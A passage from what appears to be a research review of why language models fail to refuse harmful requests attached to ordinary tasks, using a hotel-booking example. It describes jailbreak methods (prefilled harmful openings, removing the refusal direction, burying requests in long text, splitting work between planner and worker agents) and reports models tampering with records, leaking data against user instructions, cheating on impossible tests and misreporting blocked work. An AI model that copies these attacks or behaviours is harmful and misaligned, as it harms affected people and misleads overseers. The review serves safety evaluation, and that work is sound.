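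Competing objectives explain the effect best if the model must either do everything in a message or refuse all of it. A model that can book the room and decline the request for the address doesn't face that conflict. Competing objectives should therefore weaken refusal most when the two requests are closely linked, and much less when they are separate errands. Tian and Tandon told the rewriting model to put all the tasks into a shared context, which may have made them harder to separate than a customer's errands would be. They did not test separate errands.

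The second explanation is mismatched generalization. A model learns to follow instructions from a wide variety of text, but it learns to refuse from a narrower set of examples. If most of those examples contain a single harmful request, the model may know how to carry out six tasks in one message without having learned to refuse a harmful one among them. Wei and colleagues put messages with distracting requests in this category, although such messages may seem to fit competing objectives better.

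On this account, the details of a model's training should matter more than its size. The results fit, since two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models with different later training had cumulative rates of 96% and 73%, while size made no consistent difference. But the two models also differ in other ways, and their makers did not set out to vary how many mixed messages each one saw, so comparing them isn't a clean test. A cleaner test would train two copies of a model on the same harmful requests, presented alone to one copy and among ordinary tasks to the other.

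#### The first words of the reply

Refusal may also depend heavily on how a reply begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained models with their base models and found that the differences were concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply. One trained model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, began 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

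The researchers then made the untrained version of the same model start its replies with a stock refusal phrase. Its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A refusal that looks like a judgement about the whole answer may therefore depend largely on its opening words. In the opposite test, the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and the trained models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to more than 50%.

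A model would probably start its reply to the hotel message with the booking. By the time it reaches the request for the address, it has already been helpful and is past the point where it usually refuses. If this weakens refusal, a model should give out the address less often when it deals with that request first. Neither Tian and Tandon nor Wei and colleagues compared the two orders.

Some indirect evidence counts against the simplest version of this idea. When Wei and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to open its reply by committing to help, the success rate rose from 3% to 22%. When they instructed it to open with a neutral greeting, the rate rose only to 6%, or two requests out of 32 instead of one. A booking confirmation seems closer to the greeting, because it contains no promise to find the address. The opening tokens in Qi and colleagues' experiment came from a harmful answer, not from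 an answer to a different question.

Developers can also make the effect of safety training last further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply. A model trained this way should be better at refusing a harmful request after completing an ordinary task. This remains a prediction, because the evaluation covered replies that opened with harmful text rather than ordinary work.

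#### Recognising harm and refusing

A model might detect that a request is harmful and carry it out anyway. Researchers can look for this by examining activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged the activations for harmful instructions and for harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the space of activations. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing this direction made the models stop refusing harmful instructions, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including one model that refused to list the health benefits of yoga.

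The same work includes a control for length, though only on a model with 1.8 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues measured the refusal signal for 128 harmful instructions with nothing added, with random text added, and with text of the same length that an attacker had optimised. The signal stayed high with the random text and fell sharply with the optimised text. A few extra words evidently do not weaken refusal through length alone. But the random text gave the model no task to carry out, so the result may not apply to added ordinary work.

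Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a second direction in the model's activations that tracks whether a request is harmful rather than whether the model will refuse it. They asked a model whether a harmless prompt could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes. Pushing them along the refusal direction could make the model refuse the prompt, but it generally didn't change the answer about harm. In some successful attacks, activations stayed high along the harmfulness direction while dropping along the refusal direction.

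If side requests work in the same way, the model recognises the address lookup as harmful but performs it anyway, and a defender could read the harm signal directly. Zhao and colleagues built a detector of this kind. It caught 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past one model, while Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%. But if the booking lowers the harm signal itself, the detector would miss the request for the same reason the model does.

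The closest measurement suggests the second possibility. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) compared many ways of getting past refusal in older open models. Distracting tasks and poems were among those that lowered the harm signal most, but they were not the most successful attacks, so a weaker harm signal did not always mean more compliance.

The result may also depend on where the researchers measured the signal, which was at the end of the instruction. When a message ends with a harmless task, a low reading there could partly reflect that task, even if the signal was higher at the harmful request a few lines earlier. A better test for side requests would measure the signal both at the end of the harmful request and at the end of the message.

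*HARC* (2026) examined three attacks, none of which simply added ordinary tasks. One lowered the model's refusal signal, one lowered its harm signal, and one lowered both. In two of the attacks, both signals came back strongly while the model was writing its reply, but too late to stop the reply. If that also happens with side requests, a check that runs during the reply could catch some of the harmful requests the model failed to refuse at the start.

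All of this evidence comes from open models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to larger proprietary models, and that what they call the refusal direction might represent something else, such as danger.

### Long harmless text

Ordinary work can also make a conversation much longer. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined 80 harmful requests with long passages of harmless text on related subjects. The requests' success rate rose from 23.7% to 58.8% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 23.7% to 42.5% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 23% to 29% on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

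Mistral-7B's figure instead fell slightly, from 58% to 54.5%, although the model refused less often as the text grew. This is another case in which fewer refusals did not mean more harm. Shah and colleagues think the long text made the model worse at carrying out the harmful request.

The study handles repeated tries much better than it handles the comparison between direct and combined requests. The researchers ran each case 100 times and calculated a separate success rate *p* for each request. They used it to calculate the chance of at least one success in *N* tries, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and averaged the results over all requests. This avoids wrongly treating every request as equally likely to succeed.

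They also fixed the total amount of text the model could process. With a budget of 50,000 tokens, an attacker could send about 500 short requests or five requests with 10,000 tokens of harmless text each. The five long requests worked better, so extra tries alone do not explain the effect for this kind of message.

Adding random web page code had much less effect on Llama than adding passages related to the harmful request. Shah and colleagues suggest that the model pays little attention to irrelevant text, while relevant text draws its attention away from the request. If they are right, a hotel booking should do little to hide a request for bomb-making instructions. It might do more to hide the address lookup, since both tasks concern hotels and guests.

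Llama and Qwen were also safer when the harmful request came after the long text than when it came before, and the researchers propose that applications place the user's request last. When the request was in the middle, Qwen refused least often but produced the least harmful content, apparently because it often overlooked the request.

These messages differ from side requests because the harmless text asked for nothing, so the only task was the harmful one. The study therefore supports a prediction about long sessions, where pages of hotel listings and earlier messages surround a request for an address. It gives little reason to expect the same from a 30-word message.

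*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports a similar weakening when the long harmless text is the model's own reasoning. In open reasoning models, the refusal signal grew weaker the longer the model worked on a harmless puzzle. An assistant that reasons at length about room rates before it gets to the address might be at risk in the same way, although the study didn't include ordinary work of this kind.

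### Results on newer models

Most of the evidence so far comes from small or old models. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 larger models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Although newer versions have since replaced them, these models are far more capable than the ones Tian and Tandon tested.

In the condition closest to a side request, Fu and colleagues inserted a complete harmful request at a random point in text from unrelated books. They ended the prompt with a neutral question that asked for a description of the procedure in the inserted material. The table gives the percentage of 100 requests that each model did not fully carry out.

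| Model | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 96 | 92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 55 |
| Average of all 15 models | 100 | 96 | 95 |

For most of these models, a large amount of harmless text did little to weaken refusal of a plainly worded request. Gemini 3 Flash was a clear exception. It is from the same maker and generation as Gemini 3 Pro, so a result for one model in a family may not hold for another.

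The scores probably make the models look slightly safer than they are. Fu and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe only if it got the highest of five harm ratings, so partly helpful answers counted as safe. Some models may also have failed to find the request. When the researchers hid harmless requests in the same way, one of the 15 models, GPT-oss-20b, reconstructed 95% of them correctly with no added text but only 75% with 64,000 tokens. Its safety score of 99% at that length may therefore include some requests that it overlooked. The books were also unrelated to the requests, and unrelated text had the least effect in Shah and colleagues' test.

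When Fu and colleagues broke the same requests into pieces for the model to put together, the average safety score fell to 55% with no added text and 42% with 64,000 tokens of it. These requests were split up rather than attached to an ordinary task, but the results suggest that the weakness lies in recognising harm. The researchers read GPT-oss-20b's reasoning on the split requests with 16,000 tokens of added text. At its lowest reasoning effort, the model failed to recognise the harm in 72.7% of cases and gave a warning but complied in another 20.3%. At the highest effort, the figures were 13.0% and 10.0%.

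Failure to recognise harm was therefore the more common problem, and the one that extra reasoning reduced most. The hotel customer openly asks for the address, so a model has less to work out. But with the books, these models had no other task, whereas the hotel assistant also has a room to book. The same models might behave differently if the message included a real task, which a deployer could check by adding one to this test.

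## What changes when the assistant can act

An assistant that can only talk does harm through its reply, but an agent can do harm by acting before it replies. An agent also makes several decisions during a task, so a model that would refuse a harmful request in conversation might still act on it, and one that has started to act might still stop.

### From the message to the tool call

An agent works in a loop. The surrounding program gives the model the system prompt, a description of each tool and the user's message. The model responds with text or a structured call, which names a tool and fills in its arguments. The program runs the call and adds the result to what the model reads next. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message or reaches a limit on steps.

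For the hotel message, the model might plan to check availability, book the double room, search the guest records and report back. It could notice the problem with the address at four points:

| Point | What could reveal the problem | What stopping there achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the message | The customer asks for another guest's home address | Nobody opens the guest's record |
| Planning | One step searches the records for someone other than the customer | The agent can drop that step and keep the rest |
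| Before the call | The arguments contain the other guest's name | The record stays closed, and the room may already be booked |
| After the result | The record belongs to a different guest | The agent has the address but can leave it out of the reply |

Stopping at the last point still helps here because the agent can withhold what it has found. But if the customer had asked it to cancel the other guest's booking, the call itself would have done the harm.

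Models differ in when they refuse. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, gave eight models 375 harmful tasks in a simulated environment with 53 tools. GPT-5 made 74.8% of its refusals after it had started to act, GPT-5-Mini made 51.0%, and the other six models each made less than 10%. Late refusals still prevented a good deal of harm. GPT-5 carried out 13.7% of the harmful steps on average, compared with 55.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which nearly always refused at the start or not at all. Newer models have since replaced all eight.

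*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found that when Claude 4.5 models operated a desktop computer, almost all their refusals also came at the first step. The users' instructions in this test were harmless, and the danger came from what the agent encountered or did while carrying them out. Agents sometimes recognized the danger and went ahead anyway. In harassment tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted abusive messages and then forwarded them as instructed.

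The hotel customer asks for the address openly, so the request is visible at the step where these models are most likely to refuse. That advantage may disappear if the agent splits its work between a planner, which breaks the job into subtasks, and a worker, which carries them out. A worker told to open a guest's record and copy the address field could easily mistake this for ordinary front-desk work.

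Ding and colleagues tested the effect of such a division on 43 tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had refused all of them when working alone but not when working under a GPT-5 planner. On a rerun, Claude caused harm in 27.9% of the tasks when given the original instructions and in 79.1% when given the planner's subtasks. Claude saw the full list of subtasks, so the planner's rewording was enough to weaken its refusals. The researchers chose these tasks because the two arrangements had given different results, so the gap would probably be smaller on a random set.

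The planner also refused less often when the subtasks were smaller. In a separate set of 80 tasks, it refused 15 when it had to hand over the whole job in one piece and 5 when each piece covered at most two steps.

### Whether refusal in conversation carries over

Two tests from 2024 gave early reasons to doubt that guardrails hold when an assistant can act. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) included 110 openly malicious tasks, each requiring two to eight tools, and leading models of the time carried out many of them. BrowserART tested agents that operate a web browser. According to *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), an agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of BrowserART's 100 harmful behaviours after refusing the same requests in chat. People had rewritten the prompts for the agent, so the new wording may explain part of the difference.

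In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared chat and action more systematically. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and sent each to five open models with and without tools. A program checked the models' tool calls against 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data. The table gives percentages for requests without jailbreak wording.

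| Model | Refused in chat | Made an unsafe call when given tools | Made an unsafe call on requests it had refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 54.4 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0 | 28.9 | 22.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 35.4 | 28.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3 | 17.2 | 13.2 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7 | 11.2 | 9.8 |

A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor predictor of how safely it acted. Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen made unsafe tool calls nearly twice as often as Llama.

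The last column doesn't show that tools make every model more harmful. Only Qwen and Llama made unsafe calls with tools more often than they had failed to refuse requests in chat. Mistral, Gemma and Command R made them less often. Mistral, for example, failed to refuse 56.5% of the requests in chat but made unsafe calls on only 35.4% of them when it had tools. This comparison is rough, since a reply that isn't a refusal may still be harmless, and a model that makes no call may have failed to work out which one to make. But it suggests that tools change which requests a model complies with, and don't always increase the number.

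Gupta and colleagues changed the wording as well as the tools. The versions with tools named the tools to use, while the chat versions did not mention any, so the tools alone may not explain the difference. They also did not run the tool calls the models produced. A safety reminder in the system prompt narrowed the gap for every model, from 25% to 3% for Gemma but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

#### Refusing in words after acting

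Cartagena and Teixeira tested larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Their GAP benchmark compares what a model writes with what it does in the same run. They tested six models in six regulated fields, using simulated tools that held invented personal data. Each field had seven harmful scenarios, two with a plain request and five with a known technique for getting past refusals. Including the harmless control requests, there were 17,420 runs.

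In some runs, the model refused in its closing message after it had already made a forbidden call. Even when the system prompt told the model to verify before any call that the action was authorised, this happened in 219 runs, or about 5% of the harmful runs with that prompt. With a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its closing message in 266 runs, but it had already made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). The corresponding figure for Claude was 7.2%.

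Some of these runs may be late refusals rather than contradictions. The model makes its calls before it writes the closing message, so it could open the records, see what they contain and decline to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that they can't always tell the two apart. At the hotel, a late refusal would keep the address from the customer, but the assistant would still have opened a stranger's record without a good reason.

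With a neutral system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of the harmful runs, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of this lead to Claude's reluctance to use tools. It made no tool calls in 74% of the runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in 11% to 24%.

This seems unfair to Claude. When a message contains only a harmful request, a safe agent should make no call, so looking only at runs with a call discards most of the successful refusals. But the observation does matter for side requests, because an agent that has a room to book can't stay safe just by not using its tools. It has to make the booking call and withhold the harmful one, and none of the GAP scenarios requires that.

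Recognising an attack did not always stop the model either. In one run, Claude identified a jailbreak attempt in its reasoning and resolved not to help anyone get around security. It then requested four production passwords and keys, on the grounds that the tools had their own access controls. A keyword classifier placed 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs in this category, but nobody has measured the classifier's error rate. A hotel assistant that reasoned this way might open the other guest's record because it assumed the booking system would block anything improper.

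### Harmful requests inside ordinary work

Ma and colleagues' benchmark, OASIS, comes closer than GAP to testing a side request. It hides the harmful goal to a low, medium or high degree, sometimes by making the harmful action one step in a plausible project. Their example is a search for sellers of bomb-making materials within an agricultural chemistry project.

Nearly every model refused less often as harmful requests became more concealed. Longer tasks did not consistently help harmful steps get through. Some of the concealed tasks used jailbreak wording instead of a plausible project, and the published results combine the two, so they don't show how much embedding a harmful request in an ordinary task weakens refusal on its own.

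The models could recognise these tasks as harmful. When Ma and colleagues asked them beforehand whether a task might cause harm, the models put the probability above 99%. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 39.5% of the tasks when it had to choose its own tools. When the researchers told it which tool to use at each step, it refused 78.1%. The researchers suggest that planning leaves the model with less capacity to consider safety. Another possibility is that the list of correct tools revealed the harmful plan.

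OASIS also has no equivalent of the hotel room, because its ordinary-looking steps serve the harmful goal. Its scores cover refusals and harmful steps, not whether the agent finished a legitimate task.

#### The fraud case

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a study on Anthropic's research blog, mixes ordinary and harmful work more naturally. It uses the term "harmful compliance" for cases in which a model follows a user's harmful request. In one simulation, GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who is closing a startup.

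Marcus first asks the agent to send investors a final notice that the company will distribute $180,000. The agent finds the investor list, checks the names and sends the notices. The company's files record a $35,000 transfer to Marcus personally and include a lawyer's instruction not to send any notice until she has approved the figure. When an investor questions the amount, the agent drafts a friendly reply that leaves out the transfer. Marcus then says the line recording the transfer is outdated and asks the agent to clean up the file. The agent removes the line. It refuses only when Marcus asks it to rewrite the board minutes so that the payment appears to have been approved.

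Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models and counted the runs in which the agent tampered with company records:

| Model | Runs with tampering, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 | 17 each |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash | 13 each |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 |
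| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 each |

Recent models will clearly do harmful things in the middle of office work, but the table is less useful for ranking them. The researchers searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined this one mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so another version might have produced failures in other models. A model that never tampered in its 20 runs could also still have a true tampering rate of about 16%. A count of zero does not mean that the model refused everything, because the count leaves out the first investor notice.

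The study doesn't show whether the ordinary work made tampering more likely. To test that, the researchers would have had to give the same models the same file in a new conversation and ask them only to remove the transfer. Marcus's false explanation may also have mattered, since a stated reason can reduce refusals even when no other task is attached.

In other runs, the agent went too far in trying to stop the harm. In one, GPT-5.5 recognised the fraud after sending the notices. It leaked details from Marcus's laptop to the lawyer and later warned investors, although Marcus had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues argue that the agent should have declined to help further. By the same reasoning, the hotel assistant should withhold the address but not email the other guest or call the police.

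#### Developers' own tests

Developers publish their own test results in the system cards that accompany new models. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, divides its tests of malicious agent use into coding, computer use and influence campaigns. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of its coding agent, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on safety tests for coding and computer use.

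A result from one format may not carry over to another. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 handled single harmful messages somewhat worse than other recent Claude models but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations.

CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, a technical blog post, reports how often older Claude models refused malicious computer-use tasks without additional safeguards. Opus 4.6 refused 88.3% of the time, Opus 4.5 88.4%, Sonnet 4.5 86.1% and Haiku 4.5 77.7%. Like other refusal rates, these don't show whether an agent that refuses the harmful part of a request would still do the ordinary part, such as booking a room.

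The tests of agents therefore leave a gap:

| Test | How the harmful request arrives | Does the test score a separate ordinary task? |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Openly | No |
| Gupta and colleagues | Openly, or with jailbreak wording | No |
| GAP | Openly, or with jailbreak wording | No |
| OASIS | With varying degrees of concealment | No |
| The fraud case | During several turns of office work | No |

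AgentHarm, OASIS and GAP include harmless tasks only as separate requests. None of the five tests attaches a harmful request to an ordinary one, scores both, and compares the result with that of the same harmful request made alone. We therefore can't tell from their results how often a current agent would book the room and also give out the address.

### Hijacking tests

Tests of prompt injection pair an ordinary task with a harmful one. AgentDojo, a framework developed at ETH Zurich, gives an agent a legitimate task from a user and plants a malicious task in the data the agent reads while doing it. The agent works in a simulated office, messaging service, travel agency or bank.

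CAISI developed its stronger attacks on the 2024 model using some of AgentDojo's office tasks and measured their success on others. The attacks also worked in the other three settings, so they did not depend on the details of one job. Success varied widely between malicious tasks. Attacks often persuaded the agent to download and run a harmful program. They succeeded less often at getting it to steal and delete the user's files, but that would have done far more damage than sending a harmless email. An average over such different tasks is a poor guide to any one of them, and the same would be true of side requests.

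*When AI Agents Ask, Attackers Can Answer* (Siegel, 2026) describes an attack in which the planted instruction reaches the agent by a route closer to the user. The article covers ASPI, a benchmark from the company Scale with 728 combinations of task and attack. Each combination runs once with complete instructions from the user and once with a detail missing, so that the agent has to ask for it and the attack arrives with the answer.

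For several models, attacks succeeded ten times as often when they came with the answer the agent needed. Only Claude Opus 4.7 resisted attacks well both with and without the answer. Without added defences, attacks succeeded 35.7% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 24.3% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Filtering suspicious text reduced both rates but could not reliably separate the attack from the answer.

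#### Why the results do not transfer directly

An agent can reject a planted instruction because of its source, but a side request comes from the user, so the agent can reject it only because of its content. The ASPI results suggest that this difference matters a great deal. If a model resists a malicious task in a web page but carries it out when it arrives with the user's answer, it probably rejected the task because of its source, which gives no protection against a side request. A low success rate for hijacking could therefore make an agent look safer than it would be with a customer like the one at the hotel.

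A high hijacking rate, on the other hand, can overstate how often harmful side requests would succeed, since many planted tasks are wrong only because the user did not ask for them. One of CAISI's five tasks was to send a harmless email to an untrusted recipient, and an agent that sent the same email at its user's request would be doing its job. Hijacking rates are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the success rate of side requests.

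The design of these tests would be easier to reuse here than their results. Researchers could move the malicious task from the planted text into the user's message, remove tasks that become legitimate when a user asks for them, and add runs with the harmful task alone. AgentDojo's travel setting could include a case very like the hotel example.

### Scoring actions as well as words

ASPI also shows that an agent can complete the user's task correctly while carrying out the attacker's task, with no sign of it in the output. A test that checks only the user's task, such as whether a room was booked, would count that run as a success.

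The closing message can be just as misleading. In some GAP runs, GPT-5.2 replaced sensitive details in its text with "[REDACTED]" while its tool calls contained the real Social Security numbers and dates of birth. Anyone who read only the text would have thought the model was protecting people's privacy.

A scorer therefore needs three kinds of evidence: the closing message, the tool calls with their arguments, and the final state of the systems the agent could change. Here is what each would contain in four possible runs of the hotel task:

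| What the agent does | Closing message | Tool calls | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books the room and declines the lookup | Confirms the room, declines the address | Booking only | Room booked |
| Opens the guest's record, then declines to share it | Confirms the room, declines the address | Booking and lookup | Room booked |
| Emails the address to the customer and mentions only the room | Confirms the room | Booking, lookup and email | Room booked, address sent |
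| Tries to book but gets an error, then reports success | Confirms the room, declines the address | Failed booking | No room |

Only the tool calls distinguish the first two runs, because reading a record does not change the final state. A check of the final state is still needed to show reliably that the last customer has no room.

AgentHarm already graded agents mainly on their actions. For most tasks, a program checked whether the agent had called the right tools with the right arguments, and sometimes in the right order. A language model judged only narrow questions, such as whether a phishing email was convincing. Andriushchenko and colleagues checked every message the agent wrote for refusals, because agents sometimes refused after running several tools.

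Testers still have to decide what counts as harm. Ding and colleagues count only concrete outcomes, so an agent that visits a phishing site without entering any details counts as safe. Cartagena and Teixeira count a forbidden call even if another program blocks it. An agent that opened the guest's record without disclosing the address would pass the first standard but fail the second. A hotel would probably want both figures, to know whether the guest came to harm and how much the hotel depends on its other safeguards.

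The rule for forbidden calls also has to work for mixed requests. In four of GAP's six fields, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counts as forbidden. In the hotel example, that rule would penalise an agent for opening the customer's own booking. A fair rule would have to depend on whose record the agent opened.

*SEAM* (2026) tests agents on harms that become apparent only when the agent combines information from several screens. It pairs every harmful task with a harmless twin that differs in one fact. For the hotel, the twin could be a request for the address on the customer's own booking. An agent that declines both requests hasn't shown that it can recognise the harmful one, and an agent that fails at both may not know how to use the guest records.

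A scorer should also check what a model does after a call fails. Cartagena and Teixeira noticed that when their system blocked a forbidden call, some models stopped, while others retried with different tools or, in extreme cases, reported completing the blocked task.

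## What an impossible or refused first request does to the next one

A failed request usually stays in the conversation, so the model reads it again before answering the next one. Suppose the hotel customer asks for the other guest's address only in a second message. The first request might have been impossible (booking a room for 31 February), refused (listing every guest's home address), or completed (booking the double room for Friday).

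One claim is that assistants are more likely to comply with a request that follows an impossible task. There are three plausible explanations, and they predict different results.

One possible explanation is that the model tries to make up for failure. Developers train assistants to satisfy users, so a model that has just disappointed a customer might be more likely to comply with the customer's next request. If so, any failure should have this effect, whatever the first request was about.

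Another possible explanation is contrast. A request for one address may seem modest after a request for all of them. This should work only if the first request was worse than the second, so it shouldn't apply when the first request is impossible but harmless, such as booking a room for a date that doesn't exist.

Any earlier exchange could also matter simply because it changes the text the model is responding to. In that case, a successful booking could have as much effect as a failed one, and either could make the model more or less likely to refuse the next request.

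### Impossible tasks

No published experiment seems to have given a model an impossible task and then measured how it responded to an unwanted request from the user. Researchers mostly use impossible tasks to test whether a model cheats on the task itself. *ImpossibleBench*, for example, changes programming tasks so that the tests contradict the written instructions, and a model can pass only by exploiting the tests.

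Models often cheat when a coding task is impossible. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of 120 runs on impossible coding tasks, although it had not endorsed a shortcut in any of 200 written dilemmas. Across three models, only 27% of the runs with cheating included a clear explanation of the conflict to the user.

Agents may also use tools they should avoid when the normal one fails. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, gave seven open models a normal tool and a risky one that the prompt warned against. In some runs the normal tool worked after a retry, and in others it failed permanently. Permanent failure raised the use of the risky tool in 18 of 21 combinations of model and scenario. A hotel agent with a broken booking tool might likewise use a risky one to get the room, but the result doesn't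 show how the agent would treat a new request for an address.

In the closest experiment, from *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B puzzles, some of which had no solution, and rejected its answers up to seven times. They then gave it a chance to misbehave, which, depending on the scenario, meant claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle, opening a forbidden answer key, agreeing with a false statement or giving up. The model misbehaved 65% of the time after seven rejections and 49% after seven neutral replies.

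Almost all of this increase came from the model opening the answer key, which it did 38 percentage points more often. The answer key gave it a way to finish the task it was failing at. Agreeing with a user's false statement, which is more like granting a side request, contributed little. The effect also didn't carry over to a separate test of correcting arithmetic errors.

Gemma may be an unusual case as well. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) scored how frustrated models' replies sounded when users kept rejecting their answers. More than 70% of the eight-turn conversations with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma reached a high frustration score, compared with less than 1% of those with models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. With everyday requests, no model reached that score before the third turn, so a single failed booking would probably have little effect even on Gemma.

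Any such state may also fade quickly. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a pattern of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with desperation. The pattern grew stronger with each failure on an impossible coding task and subsided once a cheating solution passed the tests. Artificially strengthening it made the model cheat more often. But such patterns mostly reflected what the model was currently writing, not a lasting mood. In Jhaveri and colleagues' experiment, the replies also stopped sounding frustrated after one neutral message, although the model's answers to a mood questionnaire stayed more negative.

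A model's apology for a failure is a poor guide to what it does next. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports that models apologised in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges and 42.4% of replies to strong ones, with no matching rise in how often they changed their position. In the games in *From Apology to Action* (2026), models could compensate the other player as well as apologise. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini sometimes did so after exploiting the other player, but when both players had acted selfishly, the same models apologised and gave no compensation. An assistant that can't book 31 February hasn't wronged anyone, so there is little reason to expect it to give out an address to make up for the failure.

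These findings would matter more if the second request offered a way to complete the first. Suppose the hotel is full, and the customer asks who has the last double room in order to propose a swap. The guest records could now help secure the room, so the request is more like the answer key or the risky tool than a separate task.

### Refused requests

The closest evidence on how a model treats the user's next request comes from conversations in which it refused the first one. When a person makes a large request, is refused and then asks for less, psychologists call it the door-in-the-face technique. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) summarises fifty years of research on the technique in people. In the original field experiment, by Cialdini and colleagues in 1975, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing a larger one,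 compared with 16.7% of those asked only for the smaller one. Later reviews found a reliable but much smaller average effect, and an excessive opening request can make people less willing to agree.

Jordan tested the technique on nine production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. Each of the 60 test questions asked which institution of a given kind the model thought was worst in some respect, such as which advertising agency was most complacent about its known problems. The larger version asked the model to rank every such institution, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed.

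Each model received each question, worded identically, ten times in each of four conditions: alone, after the larger version, after a harmless factual question on the same topic, and after a large request on an unrelated topic that was also designed to be refused. Two judge models from other companies labelled every reply, and Jordan counted a reply as compliance only if both agreed.

The table shows how often each model complied with the direct request, and by how many percentage points that changed in the other conditions.

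| Model | Direct request, % | After an answered question | After an unrelated refusal | After the refused larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3 | −18.5 | +16.8 | +36.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | −6.2 | +10.7 | +25.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | −15.6 | −6.5 | +16.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | −3.7 | +0.3 | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | −34.5 | −12.8 | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | −10.5 | −11.8 | −2.2 |
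| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | −17.8 | −23.8 | −15.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | −29.5 | −30.5 | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | −24.0 | −25.8 | −23.0 |

The comparison for unrelated refusals has its own direct baseline, which is why Haiku 4.5 could fall by slightly more than 29.8 points.

After refusing a larger version of the request, Opus 5 complied 65.8% of the time instead of 29.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had started from a similar rate, almost stopped complying. On 29 of the 60 questions, the earlier refusal made Opus 5 more likely to comply and Gemini 3.1 Pro less likely, and the reverse never happened. Only the changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were too small to be statistically significant.

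The company that made a model is a better guide to how its willingness changed than the model's capability is, although Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 moved in the opposite direction from the other four Anthropic models. Differences in capability don't explain the pattern. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.5, but its willingness rose less, and the largest OpenAI and Google models in the test both became less willing.

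#### What this means for the three reasons

After refusing an unrelated request, only two models, Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, complied more often with the next one, while five complied significantly less often. This suggests that models don't generally compensate for a refusal by complying with the next request.

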